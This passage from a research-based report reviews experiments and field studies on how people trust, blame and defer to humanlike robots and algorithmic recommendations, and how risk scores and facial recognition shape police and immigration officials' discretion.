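Yet participants who found the chatbot more humanlike trusted it more. The correlation was 0.39 for trust in its competence and 0.59 for trust in its goodwill, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. Reani and colleagues infer that the cues work indirectly, through how humanlike each person finds the machine. This is possible, but the study randomised only which chatbot participants used, not how humanlike it seemed to them. Someone who liked the advice may have rated the chatbot highly on everything. The null result for the cues is the safer guide to what a designer can achieve with a photograph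 and a name.

The link between human-likeness and trust was weaker among people who said they knew more about finance. Experienced officers might likewise be harder to sway than the public about policing. But they may know no more than anyone else about the robot's software, which is often what they would need to judge.

The two experiments by Christoforakos and colleagues tested voice and gesture. In one, 155 people watched videos of Pepper, a commercial humanoid robot, guessing which of three shells hid an object. It guessed correctly either three times out of four or once. In some videos it spoke and pointed, and the introduction to the study gave its name. In the others it was nameless and silent and showed its answers on a tablet. Participants trusted the robot more when it guessed well, at 3.03 against 2.10 on a seven-point scale. The humanlike cues had no significant effect on trust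 and did not change how much the robot's accuracy affected it.

In the other experiment, 157 people watched Pepper advise a player. The warm version consoled him after a loss and gave him correct advice, while the cold version belittled him, misled him and gloated. Participants rated the warm robot's trustworthiness at 3.37 out of 5 and the cold one's at 2.22. Again, the name, voice and gestures made no significant difference and did not alter the effect of warmth.

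Christoforakos and colleagues use "warmth" to cover the robot's conduct as well as its tone, since the warm robot helped and the cold one cheated. They did not test a robot that misled the player in a kind voice, which is the case that matters most for policing.

The cues did make the robot seem more competent in the first experiment. Participants rated its competence at 3.79 out of 7 when it spoke and gestured and at 3.35 when it did not, although it guessed equally well in both cases. This is a small case of idealisation, since speech and gestures are no evidence of skill at the game. The result came from an exploratory analysis and was only just significant, so it needs repeating.

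### When human-likeness does raise trust

Other researchers have found that humanlike design raises trust. *When Readability and Source Retention Diverge* (2026), a paper on AI translation, describes an experiment by Waytz and colleagues in which people trusted a self-driving vehicle more when it had humanlike features. It also cites a robot study by Natarajan and Gombolay in which anthropomorphism was among the strongest predictors of trust and compliance. Reani and colleagues cite a meta-analysis that found that anthropomorphism has a robust positive effect on trust in human-robot interaction.

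The null results don't refute such an average, because the cues in those experiments were weak. Pepper had the same body in every video, and participants rated its human-likeness at only 2.56 out of 5 when it spoke and gestured, compared with 1.94 when it did not. Experiments that compare a plain computer with an animated character create a much bigger contrast. Christoforakos and colleagues report that another meta-analysis, by Hancock and colleagues, found that a robot's reliability and its rates of failure and false alarms predicted trust. Humanlike design probably raises trust somewhat on average, but less than good performance does.

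The evidence on body and responsiveness is more limited. The Tel Aviv robot also kept the same body throughout, and in experiments on simulated decisions to kill, a humanlike form had only a small effect. In *From Fixed to Flexible*, Jayasiriwardene, Zhou and colleagues (2026) let 60 people adjust a chatbot's personality with sliders as they talked to it, and report that participants saw it as more humanlike and trusted it more. But the participants, unlike people at a checkpoint, could also choose the personality they liked, so the chatbot's responsiveness may not explain the result.

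Humanlike design may matter more after a machine has made mistakes. Christoforakos and colleagues describe work by De Visser and colleagues, which found that trust in a humanlike agent was more resistant to breaking down, particularly when people were unsure how well the agent was performing. Officers are often unsure of this, because a mistaken detention may never come to light. So even if a soft voice adds little to an officer's trust in a robot at first, it might keep him trusting it after several wrongful detentions.

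### Blame for the machine and for people

Attributing a mind to a machine also affects whom people blame when it does harm. Waytz, Epley and Cacioppo (2010) note in *Social Cognition Unbound* that seeing an agent as humanlike can affect whether people hold it accountable. Joo tested this in three studies, measuring how much people attributed agency, which includes planning and intending, and experience, which includes feeling.

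In the first study, 180 people each read three stories drawn from real incidents, such as photo software that labelled a man's Black friends as gorillas. They divided the responsibility among the AI, its programmer, the company and the government. The AI received about 8% on average. For each extra point participants gave the AI on a seven-point scale of how much of a mind it had, its share rose by 3.8 percentage points and the company's fell by about 3.

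This was only a correlation, so in the second study Joo gave some of the 163 participants a humanlike description of the AI. In one story it became Tay, a tall 30-year-old man who likes hiking and has a dog. Participants rated each party's fault separately from 1 to 7. The AI scored 3.03 with the description and 2.36 without it, but the other parties were not blamed any less. The company's score rose from 5.63 to 6.04, but the change was not significant. The description did not make participants like or trust the AI more, so people can blame a machine more for its apparent mind without trusting it more.

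In the third study, participants again divided 100% of the blame. All 101 read about an AI that had shown violent videos to a three-year-old, described either as an algorithm or as Tony, who plays the guitar. They assigned 10.2% of the blame to Tony and 5.8% to the algorithm. The company received 23.2% when the AI was presented as Tony and 29.5% when it was presented as an algorithm. Joo used one-sided tests, which count only a difference in the predicted direction. Neither result would have been significant at the 5% level in the more usual two-sided test.

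If participants must divide blame into shares that add up to 100%, any extra blame for the AI has to reduce someone else's share. When they could blame each party without a fixed total, the AI's personality did not reduce the blame they gave the company. The evidence that a humanlike machine attracts blame is therefore stronger than the evidence that it reduces blame for the people responsible for it.

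The people responsible for a machine's decisions may still try to deflect blame onto it, even when it isn't humanlike. Joo recalls that in 2020 Stanford's medical centre included only 7 of more than 1,300 resident physicians in its first allocation of Covid vaccines. Its leaders apologised and pointed to a "very complex" algorithm, and some of the protesting doctors also chanted against it.

*Anthropomorphism-based causal and responsibility attributions to robots* describes an experiment in which Hinds and colleagues found that people blamed a humanlike robot more than a machinelike one for a failed task. In another experiment, Kim and Hinds found that people gave a robot more of the blame or credit when it seemed to act on its own, even when its independent behaviour had contributed nothing to the task.

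None of Joo's stories involved an officer. The closest equivalent is the company's AI management team in the third study, which shared the final decision on whether videos were safe for children. Its share of the blame hardly changed, at 30.1% with Tony and 31.0% without him. If the public judged policing the same way, an officer who had the final say would get about the same share of the blame for a wrongful detention, however humanlike the robot was. The manufacturer might get a smaller share, although it could correct the software more easily than the officer could.

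## When people follow a machine against their own judgement

Most of the experiments so far recorded what people thought of a machine. The officer at the railway station also has to choose whether to follow the robot's recommendation. A smaller group of experiments measured this kind of choice by having a machine contradict people's judgements or a robot give them orders. People often deferred, even when the machine's behaviour had given them no reason to trust it. How humanlike the machine looked made little difference.

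### A robot that advised at random

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) reports the most informative of these experiments. Participants played the operator of an armed drone flying over 12 destinations. At each one, they saw eight aerial photographs for 650 milliseconds each, four marked with a symbol for enemy fighters and four with a symbol for civilians. One photograph then reappeared without its symbol. Participants said which symbol it had carried and how confident they were, and then a robot gave its opinion. Participants answered again and decided whether to fire a missile.

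Beforehand, the researchers showed participants pictures of children and of the devastation after a drone strike. They also said that sparing an enemy would lead to civilian deaths, so that never firing would not seem a safe choice. The robot said that it could make mistakes and that the final decision was the participant's. It could not actually process images, and it disagreed with the participant in half the trials, whatever the photograph had shown. Participants never learned whether an answer was right.

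In the laboratory experiment, 135 students reversed their identification in 58.3% of disagreements with the robot. When the robot agreed with them, they almost never changed their answer. Their first answers were right in 72.1% of all trials, but when the robot disagreed, only 53.8% of their final answers were right, little better than chance. They also reversed their decision to fire or withdraw in 61.9% of disagreements. In the online experiment, 423 American adults reversed their answers in 67.3% of disagreements, and accuracy fell from 65.0% to 41.3%.

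In the laboratory experiment, participants gave up an estimated 38 right answers and corrected about 20 wrong ones in every 100 disagreements, assuming their first answers were as accurate in those trials as in the rest. They abandoned 53% of their right answers and 72% of their wrong ones. If they had switched 58.3% of the time regardless of whether they were right, their accuracy would have been about 46%. They therefore kept some ability to tell when they had made a mistake, but not enough to make up for the bad advice.

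The online figures are harder to interpret. If participants had switched at the same 67.3% rate whether they were initially right or wrong, their accuracy should have been about 45%, but Holbrook and colleagues report 41.3%. Yet their statistical model indicates that online participants, too, were less likely to switch when they had been right.

The robot's agreement also gave participants unwarranted confidence. In both experiments, those who kept their answer after the robot agreed became about 16 points more confident on a 100-point scale, although the robot agreed at random. A police force could count how often officers change their minds after a robot contradicts them, but it would have more trouble noticing when an officer who was already wrong became more confident because the robot happened to agree.

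### How much a disagreement should count

Whether to follow a machine that disagrees depends on how often each party is right. Suppose there are two options, one of them correct. The officer chooses correctly with probability *p* and the machine with probability *q*, and their errors are independent. They can disagree because the machine is right and the officer wrong, which has probability *q*(1 − *p*), or because the officer is right and the machine wrong, which has probability *p*(1 − *q*). When they disagree, the probability that the machine is right is therefore

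*q*(1 − *p*) / [*q*(1 − *p*) + *p*(1 − *q*)]

When a person and a robot disagree, the robot is more likely to be right only if it is more accurate overall. In the laboratory experiment, the average student was right 72.1% of the time and the robot 50% of the time, so the robot was right in only 27.9% of disagreements.

The table applies the formula to officers and machines of different accuracy.

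| Machine's overall accuracy | Machine right in a disagreement, if the officer is right 72.1% of the time | Machine right in a disagreement, if the officer is right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 28% | 10% |
| 80% | 61% | 31% |
| 90% | 78% | 50% |
| 95% | 88% | 68% |

A machine's overall accuracy can overstate how reliable it is when an officer disagrees with it, because that figure includes all the easy cases on which they agree. If the machine is right 95% of the time and the officer 90%, the machine can still be wrong in nearly a third of the cases where they disagree.

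The errors of an officer and a machine may not be independent, because the same blurred photograph can mislead both. This would change the percentages in the table, but following the machine would still improve accuracy on average only if the machine was right more often than the officer.

The rule changes when one mistake is worse than the other. If wrongly detaining someone is three times as bad as wrongly releasing him, an officer who favours release should follow a machine's recommendation to detain only if the recommendation is more than 75% likely to be right.

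An officer's accuracy also varies from case to case. He may nearly always be right when he feels sure but do no better than chance when he feels lost, and then following even a machine that guesses would not make him less accurate. The students' behaviour partly fits this. Those who kept their answer when the robot disagreed had an average initial confidence of 66 out of 100, compared with 49 for those who reversed.

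Participants could not have done this calculation, because they didn't know how accurate the robot was. In principle they could have worked out its accuracy from how often it disagreed with them, since a machine that disagrees half the time with someone who does better than chance must be right only half the time. But this robot disagreed six times in 12 trials, and one that was right 90% of the time would have disagreed with the average student about four times, a difference few people would notice.

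Their main mistake was therefore to assume that the robot was good at the task. The online participants rated its ability at 3.78 out of 5 and their own at 2.85, though they had seen no evidence that it could identify anything. This form of idealisation is understandable, because people don't expect researchers to give them a partner that answers at random.

### Competence, doubt and a humanlike body

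The online experiment compared three machines. The first was an animated humanoid with facial expressions and gestures. The second was a motionless device with cameras, and it spoke the same lines in the same voice. The third looked like the second but, after explaining the task aloud, gave its opinions only in a text box and did not react to participants' choices.

Participants reversed their identifications in 67.9% of disagreements with the humanoid, 68.9% with the talking device and 65.1% with the device that used text. Conversation therefore added about three percentage points, and a humanlike body added nothing more. In the laboratory experiment, it made no significant difference whether a life-sized robot sat in the room or appeared on a screen.

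The interactive robots also put some pressure on participants by thanking those who changed their minds and repeating their objections to those who didn't. The device with the text box did neither, but people still deferred to it almost two-thirds of the time.

Holbrook and colleagues attribute much of the effect to perceived competence. In both experiments, participants who rated the robot as more intelligent were more likely to reverse their answers when it disagreed. However, they gave these ratings after the task, and someone who has just given in to a robot several times has a reason to think it intelligent. The researchers also did not vary the robot's apparent competence or the difficulty of the photographs, so the evidence that competence and doubt matter is correlational. The chatbot and shell-game experiments in the previous section did vary competence, and they support the competence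 explanation, but they measured trust and not whether people changed their decisions.

The small effect of the humanoid body may not hold for every kind of decision. The contrast between the machines was weak, since participants rated the humanoid only 2.61 out of 5 for human-likeness, against 2.30 for the device with the text box. A face also gives a machine no advantage over a camera in recalling a symbol. Holbrook and colleagues suggest that a humanlike body may matter more in social tasks, such as judging someone's intentions. The officer at the railway station faces such a task when he has to decide what to make of a man who keeps changing his story.

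The researchers also did not compare a courteous robot with a rude one, so their results show how readily people follow a machine that seems capable, but not how much a humane manner would add.

### A faulty guide in a fire alarm

Danger and time pressure might make people follow machines they would otherwise ignore. In *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (2016), Robinette, Li and colleagues had a robot lead volunteers to a meeting room, then simulated a fire with artificial smoke and an alarm. When the volunteers came out, the robot pointed them to an exit at the back of the building, away from the marked door they had come in through. All 26 followed it, although half had seen it perform badly a few minutes earlier.

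Georgia Tech Research Institute's *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016) describes some of these failures. The robot led some volunteers into the wrong room and went round in circles before it found the right one. It was brightly coloured, with lights and white pointers, but it had no kind face or soft voice. The words "Emergency Guide Robot" on its side may have been enough to make people think it knew the building.

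In small follow-up studies, the robot pointed to a dark room with no visible exit, and most participants still did not leave the way they had come in. Some headed for the room, according to Georgia Tech. *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research* warns that evacuees may also lose time by waiting for a robot to appear before they start to leave.

The same researchers had found the opposite in computer simulations without a realistic emergency, where people did not trust a robot that had already made mistakes. This fits algorithm aversion, the tendency to abandon a machine after seeing it make mistakes, sometimes even when it still does better than a person.

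Ullrich and colleagues suggest that people may trust a robot more when their own safety depends on it, and that following it may let them shift responsibility onto it. The Georgia Tech researchers thought the robot might have become an authority figure for people who had to decide quickly. But danger was not the only difference between the real and simulated evacuations, since the volunteers in the real building also had a physical robot in front of them. They may also have guessed that a university would not lead them into a fire, and so seen no risk in following the robot.

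There was also no human guide for comparison, and people in an unfamiliar building might have followed a caretaker or an arrow taped to the wall just as readily. Over-reliance doesn't require time pressure, since participants in the drone experiments could study the final photograph for as long as they liked and still gave way to the machine in most disagreements.

Algorithm aversion could protect people from a bad machine, but only if they can see its mistakes. The participants in the drone study never saw any. An officer will notice if a patrol robot drives into a wall or matches a woman's face to a man's warrant, and he may then distrust even its good advice. But mistaken detentions are rarely discovered, so he may become too suspicious of its navigation and remain too trusting of its judgements about people.

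### Orders from a robot

People may also follow a machine because it seems to have authority, whether or not they think it is competent. In the psychologist Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments in the 1960s, an experimenter ordered volunteers to give another person what they believed were increasingly strong electric shocks. *Obedience to robot. Humanoid robot as an experimenter in Milgram paradigm* (Grzyb, Maj and Doliński, 2023) describes a milder version in which either a robot or a professor gave the orders. According to Science in Poland's *People will do harm when a robot tells them to*, 18 of the 20 participants in each group pressed all ten buttons.

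This may be due more to the procedure than to the robots. Grzyb and Dolinski (2025), in *Becoming a teacher can reduce obedience compared to being solely an examiner*, also found 90% obedience in the standard version of a similar ten-switch procedure. When nearly everybody obeys, the procedure can hardly distinguish a strong authority from a weaker one. With groups of only 20, the comparison could also miss a real difference of almost 20 percentage points.

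In *Placing robots in positions of authority*, Cormier, Newman and colleagues (2013) found that people given tedious orders obeyed a robot experimenter less than a human one. IEEE Spectrum's *Study Suggests That You Will Obey Your Future Robot Boss* puts the obedience rates at 46% for the robot and 86% for a person in a lab coat. The robot was a Nao, a small humanoid that IEEE Spectrum describes as non-threatening in design and voice. The researchers note that people may take a robot's unusual order for a malfunction, or may see the person behind the robot as the real authority.

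In *Robot Authority in Human-Robot Teaming*, Haring, Satterfield and colleagues (2021) measured how long people would continue with a task they wanted to stop. Participants practised finding hostile vehicles in blurry radar images and could ask to move on to a test when they felt ready. Fake scores slightly above the pass mark gave them reason to think they were ready. But each time they asked, a coach urged them to continue, using increasingly firm prompts adapted from Milgram. Practice ended at the fifth request.

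The researchers tested 60 civilians and then 91 cadets at the US Air Force Academy. The coaches were a person, a Nao and a Roomba vacuum cleaner with a camera on top. The cadet study also included a Baxter, a mechanical-looking humanoid about six feet tall. The table shows the average number of minutes participants continued after first asking to stop.

| Coach | Civilians | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
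| Person | 21.5 | 27.6 |
| Nao | 9.6 | 8.8 |
| Modified Roomba | 9.8 | 11.4 |
| Baxter | Not tested | 7.8 |

Participants obeyed a person for at least twice as long as they obeyed any robot. How long they obeyed did not differ significantly between the robots, although one was a small humanoid and another a modified vacuum cleaner. The cadets had military training that emphasises obedience, but they continued with a robot for about as long as the civilians did.

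These results count against the idea that people simply submit to machines. Even so, participants worked for about ten more minutes at a robot's request, and just as carefully as those with a human coach. Haring and colleagues had no group without a coach, so it is unclear how much of this was due to the robot. Some participants also complained that the coach's feedback did not help much, which may have weakened the coach's authority.

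A wish to please the experimenter could explain some of the obedience in all these studies, since a researcher had introduced the robot and presumably wanted people to cooperate with it. This explanation is less convincing for the radar task, because the experimenter had left the room and participants, some of whom talked back to the robot in strong language, seemed unaware that she was still watching.

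A police robot might have more authority than a robot coach. In *Meta-Milgram* (2014), Haslam, Loughnan and Perry combined data from 21 of Milgram's conditions, with 740 participants in total, and found that obedience depended partly on how directive and how legitimate the experimenter was. A robot with a police cap and a line to the police warning centre would probably seem more legitimate than a Nao in a laboratory. But authority may make a robot's advice less persuasive. In a 2021 experiment by Saunderson and Nejat, a robot was better at persuading people to change their answers when it acted as a peer than when it controlled their rewards and penalties.

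Two studies of robot guards come closer to policing. In *Would You Obey an Aggressive Robot* (Agrawal and Williams, 2018), a PR2 robot directed people in a field experiment. About 60% complied, and those who refused thought the robot was more aggressive. A gentler impression may have made people more willing to obey, or those who obeyed at once may have seen less of the robot's sterner behaviour.

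In the other study, people took as much food when a robot guarded it as when no robot was there, according to ZME Science (2016). Matthias Scheutz, a computer scientist at Tufts University, thought people did not expect the robot to object or report them. The traffic robots in Hangzhou can do both, so a rider who moves back behind the line may be acting out of fear of being reported rather than trust in the robot.

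### Advice on a moral question

Whether to detain a man without papers is partly a question of fairness, whereas whether a photograph shows an enemy or a civilian is a question of fact. Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl reported in 2023 that ChatGPT's moral advice was inconsistent but still influenced users' judgement. In *Robots in the moral loop* (2025), Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues tested moral advice on 62 US military cadets. Each cadet had worked with an adviser in command-and-control exercises for three months. The adviser was a Furhat humanoid robot for 41 cadets and a person for the other 21.

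The cadets then considered an imaginary war and chose among five ways of dividing the deaths between soldiers and civilians. Sacrificing all the civilians would lead to the fewest deaths, about 4 million, while sacrificing all the soldiers would lead to about 6 million. The cadets first chose without advice, and then their adviser recommended in writing that they minimise total deaths. Twenty of the 41 with a robot adviser changed their answer, as did 10 of the 21 with a human adviser.

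The same adviser then recommended minimising civilian deaths, and 28 of these 30 cadets changed their answer again. By the end, about two-thirds of all the cadets had returned to their original choice. Nearly all the others had become more protective of civilians than at the start.

The robot and the human seem equally influential, at 48.8% and 47.6%, but with so few cadets the true rates could differ by 25 percentage points. Tossell and colleagues had no group that answered the question three times without advice. Asking people again straight after a recommendation suggests that they should reconsider, and some cadets may have changed their answers for that reason alone. The advice was in writing, so the robot's face and voice could have influenced the cadets only through the months they had already spent with it.

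It is unclear how many of these cadets deferred to their adviser. One wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." When explaining their choice after the first recommendation, 20% of those with a robot adviser mentioned trusting or relying on it, compared with 14% of those with a human adviser. Many more wrote about the number of lives saved. They may have found the argument convincing, or given in and thought of a reason afterwards.

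The participants closest to serving officers in these experiments were cadets, whose average age was about 19 in both cadet studies. They had been taught to follow orders, and those in Tossell and colleagues' study had also had some ethics training. But they had never had to defend a real decision to detain someone.

In both drone experiments, participants were also less willing to give up an identification of civilians than one of enemies when the machine disagreed. Holbrook and colleagues infer that people may be harder to persuade to harm someone than to spare him. If so, the officer at the railway station should find it easier to reject the robot's recommendation to detain the man than he would one to release him. But the finding may not apply to him, because a night in a cell is much less serious than a missile strike, and the participants had no superiors who would blame them for letting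 the wrong person go.

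## What happens to an officer's discretion when a machine recommends

Unlike the volunteers in these experiments, the officer at the railway station answers to a sergeant, has to fill in a form and has a career to protect. The law lets him release the man whatever the robot recommends, but the recommendation may still make release more trouble for him. Researchers have found that some officials who work with risk scores and alerts nearly always follow the machine, while others reject most of what it produces.

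### Why officers have discretion

The political scientist Michael Lipsky gave the standard account of discretion in *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980), which is about public employees, such as police officers, teachers and welfare workers, who deal with people face to face and decide a great deal for themselves. He argued that governments can't simply replace their judgement with rules, because the cases vary too much and often call for a response to the particular person. An officer can't work out from a rule book, for example, whether a man's story keeps changing because he is lying or because he is frightened.

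In Lipsky's account, officials have too many cases and too little time, so they fall back on routines and shortcuts, which in effect become the policy that the public experiences. He did not claim that discretion makes officials kind. An officer may let off young men who remind him of his nephew and arrest others. A machine that reduces his discretion could therefore remove some prejudice as well as some mercy.

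A police department can reduce an officer's discretion without any change in the law by making one lawful choice more burdensome for him than another. Suppose the officer thinks there is a 5% chance that the man will commit an offence if released. Without a machine, such an offence would mean ten hours of interviews and paperwork for the officer, so the expected work from releasing the man is half an hour. If a robot recommends detention, the officer has to spend half an hour explaining why he disagrees, and a later offence would take 40 hours of his time because the file shows that he ignored a warning. The expected work from release is now 0.5 + 0.05 × 40 = 2.5 hours.

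These figures are invented, but they show how releasing the man can become five times as burdensome for the officer even though the man is no more dangerous than before. In general, the officer has to value releasing the man at more than *r* + *pB*, where *r* is the effort of giving a reason, *p* is the chance that the release goes visibly wrong and *B* is the trouble that follows if it does. Detaining the man unnecessarily causes the officer little trouble, since nobody is likely to discover the mistake.

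At the station, this would happen in four steps. The robot flags the man before the officer has formed his own view. Its recommendation to detain him then becomes the default. To overrule it, the officer has to write down a reason. If he releases the man and the man later hurts someone, the department blames the officer for overruling the robot. No field study follows a single arrest through all four steps, so the evidence for each step comes from different tools and officials.

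### The machine frames the case

Live facial recognition shows how a machine can direct suspicion. Cameras scan the faces of people walking past, and software compares them with a watchlist of people the police are looking for. When it finds a possible match, it alerts operators in a van, who decide whether officers should stop the person. In *'Assisted' Facial Recognition and the Reinvention of Suspicion and Discretion*, Fussey, Davies and Innes report on more than 85 hours of observing these operators at work in London and South Wales between 2017 and 2019.

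An officer on the beat usually becomes suspicious because of something he has seen. With facial recognition, the computer picks out the person, and the operator starts out thinking that person may be wanted. In South Wales the alerts were colour-coded, with pink for people wanted on a warrant and amber for suspects. The software also gave each match a similarity score, which trainers in South Wales told operators to ignore so they would concentrate on the faces. Operators often read the scores aloud anyway, and in several London cases a high score tipped the decision towards a stop.

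Operators sometimes had very little time to disagree with the machine. During a deployment in Soho, an operator's radio failed, so he himself ran across Leicester Square after a man the system had flagged. A calmer look at the two pictures showed that only the wanted man had moles and that the two men's eyes were different colours. Fussey and colleagues also suggest that boredom may make operators more inclined to accept an alert, because a rare alert gives them something to do after hours of watching a screen.

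A wrong record can affect how one officer after another sees a case. In October 2024 the UK Home Office, the ministry responsible for immigration, introduced a new border watchlist system, Helios. Staff could not correct records themselves, so if one officer had worked out that a traveller was harmless, the next would presumably still have seen the same warning. Staff were also told to leave personal information out of error reports, which made it virtually impossible to identify the faulty record. The Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator, reprimanded the ministry. According to the regulator's *Home Office reprimanded after personal information failings at UK border*, inaccurate information led to people being wrongly detained for extra checks. By March 2026, staff had reported more than 6,500 incidents through a temporary system, which led to the removal of about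 5,000 incorrect records.

Some discretion moves to the people in the police who choose whom to put on the watchlist, where to park the van and how similar two faces must be before the software issues an alert. South Wales Police raised that threshold from 0.55 to 0.59 on a scale from 0 to 1, which makes each alert more likely to be right but makes the software miss more wanted people. In Soho, police tried to add local "characters" known for antisocial behaviour to the watchlist. A constable who knew such a man might have left him alone, but an alert would give the constable a reason to stop him.

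### The recommendation becomes the default

The most quoted figure on how often officers follow a machine comes from VioGén, the Spanish interior ministry's system for assessing the risk that a woman's current or former partner will attack her again. The protection she gets depends on the risk level. Spanish officials say police accept the system's score about 95% of the time, according to The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024), a New York Times report. Eticas' *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén*, an external audit done by reverse engineering, gives the same figure. Both figures could come from the ministry's data, so they may not be independent. The Markup's *Police Are Looking to Algorithms to Predict Domestic Violence* (2022) notes that Eticas had only limited data.

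The Markup describes officers overriding a score by raising the risk level by hand, and doesn't mention lowering it. If they can only raise it, an officer who thinks a score is too high can't record his disagreement, and the ministry counts him as having accepted the score.

The police may be leaving the decision to an algorithm, as Eticas concludes, but an acceptance rate of 95% doesn't prove it, because officers may have agreed with most of the scores. If an officer would have chosen the same level as the machine in a share *a* of cases, and always accepts the score in those cases, then he also accepts it in (0.95 − *a*)/(1 − *a*) of the cases where he disagrees.

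| Cases in which the officer would have chosen the same level anyway | Disagreements in which he gives way |
|---|---|
| 95% | 0% |
| 90% | 50% |
| 80% | 75% |
| 60% | 88% |

If officers agreed with the score 80% of the time, they would be giving way in disagreements more often than participants in the drone experiments did, but if they agreed 95% of the time, they would not be deferring at all. The police could find out whether officers are deferring by asking for their own assessment before showing them the score.

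The Star reports that current or former partners have killed at least 247 women since 2007 after VioGén had assessed them. In a judicial review of 98 of these killings, 55 of the women had scores of negligible or low risk. Because the review covered only women who had died, it can't be used to work out how often low scores are wrong. According to the interior ministry, about 8% of women with a negligible score and 14% of those with a low score have reported being harmed again.

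The killings also don't show that officers would have judged better alone. AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* quotes Juanjo Medina, a criminologist who has compared such tools, calling VioGén "among the best things available". Officers who usually accept its scores may be right to do so. An override matters most when the officer knows something the questionnaire doesn't cover, such as that a man who has never hit his former wife rings her doorbell every night. The woman could also object to a low score, but Eticas reports that only 35% of women knew theirs.

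Facial recognition operators followed their machines far less consistently. The next table adds up the alerts that Fussey and colleagues list for each deployment. Operators departed from the machine when they judged an alert not credible.

| Deployments | Alerts | Judged credible | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| London, six deployments, 2018–19 | 43 | 27 | 63% |
| South Wales, Champions League final, 2017 | 2,632 | 78 | 3% |
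| South Wales, later deployments to March 2018 | 268 | 80 | 30% |

The article's text gives slightly different London figures, 26 of 42, but the contrast with South Wales is large either way. At the football final, many of the watchlist photographs were poor, and the many false alerts left operators bored and frustrated. The force later improved its photographs and installed a better algorithm, so operators had reason to accept more alerts. In London, alerts were rare, and officers heard at a briefing that the system was "100% effective" at spotting people on the watchlist.

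London operators also treated a stop as the default. Whenever they disagreed about an alert, they decided to stop the person, whereas operators in South Wales sometimes did not. Identity checks confirmed only 9 of the 27 matches that London operators had judged credible. Some of the other 18 may have been correct, because a match stays unverified if the person disappears into the crowd before officers can check. After London operators decided that one match was wrong, they rejected slightly more of the later ones, as algorithm aversion would predict.

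An identity check can quickly correct a false match, although the person has still had to put up with being stopped. If the robot recommends detaining the man at the railway station because he seems likely to abscond, no similar check can correct a mistake, since nobody can look up whether he would have absconded.

### Departing from it takes a written reason

The clearest example of a tool that demands reasons is the Home Office's Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC). It applies fixed rules to immigration records and recommends which action a caseworker should consider next. Caseworkers decide from files without meeting the person, so the comparison with officers on the street is only partial.

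Privacy International's *Automating the hostile environment* describes internal documents that the campaign group obtained after a year of requests. Caseworkers must explain why they reject a recommendation, but not why they accept one. They also have less time to reverse an acceptance than a rejection. Privacy International asks what would stop officials with targets and backlogs from simply approving recommendations.

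The Home Office denies pushing staff to agree with recommendations. In the ICO's *Decision notice* (2024), it says it sets no targets for accepting or rejecting recommendations and encourages staff to reject unsuitable ones. Accepting one doesn't start any action, because a caseworker still has to enter the action in another system. The ministry also says IPIC only helps choose which cases to work on and doesn't recommend whether to grant anyone bail. The regulator accepted this explanation, but it was ruling on a request for documents and did not test how caseworkers behave.

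Both accounts could be true. A manager may sincerely tell staff to reject bad recommendations, and a caseworker with 60 files left may still accept a doubtful one to avoid writing an explanation. Neither side says what share of recommendations caseworkers accept, so their accounts don't show how much having to explain a rejection changes caseworkers' decisions.

A related tool, which helps the Home Office review whether migrants on bail should keep wearing GPS ankle tags, also limits the reviewer's choices. Privacy International's *PI alerts regulator about the use of algorithms by the UK Government*, which summarises a complaint of August 2025, says that reviewers can only accept or reject the tool's recommendation, typically to keep the tag or to replace it with a tracking device not fitted to the body. An automatic "harm score" also sets the minimum time a person spends on the tag. If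 the complaint is accurate, a reviewer who thinks a migrant no longer needs any tracking has no obvious way to act on this within the tool.

Requiring reasons can also protect leniency. A 2011 Kentucky law made release without money bail the default for defendants with low or moderate risk scores, and required judges to give a reason for departing from it. Alex Albright found in *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (2019) that judges overrode this default more often for Black defendants than for white defendants with similar moderate scores. The requirement did not stop them, perhaps because a few words were enough. Constables, who are less independent than judges, might find it more daunting.

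### The officer takes the blame

The evidence is weakest on blame, because none of the studies of VioGén, facial recognition or IPIC measured how much officials feared it. The Spanish figures show that officers rarely raise a score, perhaps because they feel that a low score protects them from criticism. Without that protection, they would have a strong motive to raise the score whenever they were in doubt, since few people would blame them for protecting a woman too well. But they may also agree with the score, or know that their station doesn't have enough staff to protect more women.

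The evidence on bail judges, again a comparison, is better. In a later paper, *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright compared cases in which Kentucky judges received an explicit recommendation with cases in which they did not. Lenient recommendations made judges considerably more lenient in borderline cases. Albright argues that a recommendation gives the judge cover, because he can say he followed the official advice if a released defendant commits a violent crime.

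A machine's recommendation can protect an officer from blame, but officers need that protection less when they detain someone than when they release someone, because mistaken detentions usually stay hidden. Fear of blame should therefore push officers towards detention more strongly than towards agreeing with the machine in general.

### Officials who overrule the machine

Officials sometimes overrule a machine even when doing so takes extra effort. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, studied child-welfare workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, who decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. A software fault had caused the system to display some incorrect risk scores. The workers were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even when overruling it required a supervisor's approval.

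The child-welfare workers could check the score against the caller's allegations and the family's history. A facial recognition operator has only two pictures and perhaps a few seconds. A Spanish officer who has interviewed a frightened woman is in a position more like that of the child-welfare workers, so he might also notice a score that doesn't fit what he has heard.

Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac, in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (2019), studied judges in Virginia who received risk scores when sentencing offenders. The scores influenced the judges, who lengthened sentences for people with high scores and shortened them for people with low ones. But the judges continued to be lenient with young offenders, whom the tool tended to rate as high risk. The tool predicted reoffending, but the judges also cared about what offenders deserved, and courts have long regarded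 young people as less to blame for what they do.

An officer's freedom to accept or reject a machine's recommendation can also allow prejudice to affect the decision. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023), in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, distinguish automatic deference, in which an official follows the machine whatever it recommends, from selective adherence, in which he follows it when its advice fits his stereotypes and otherwise relies on his own judgement.

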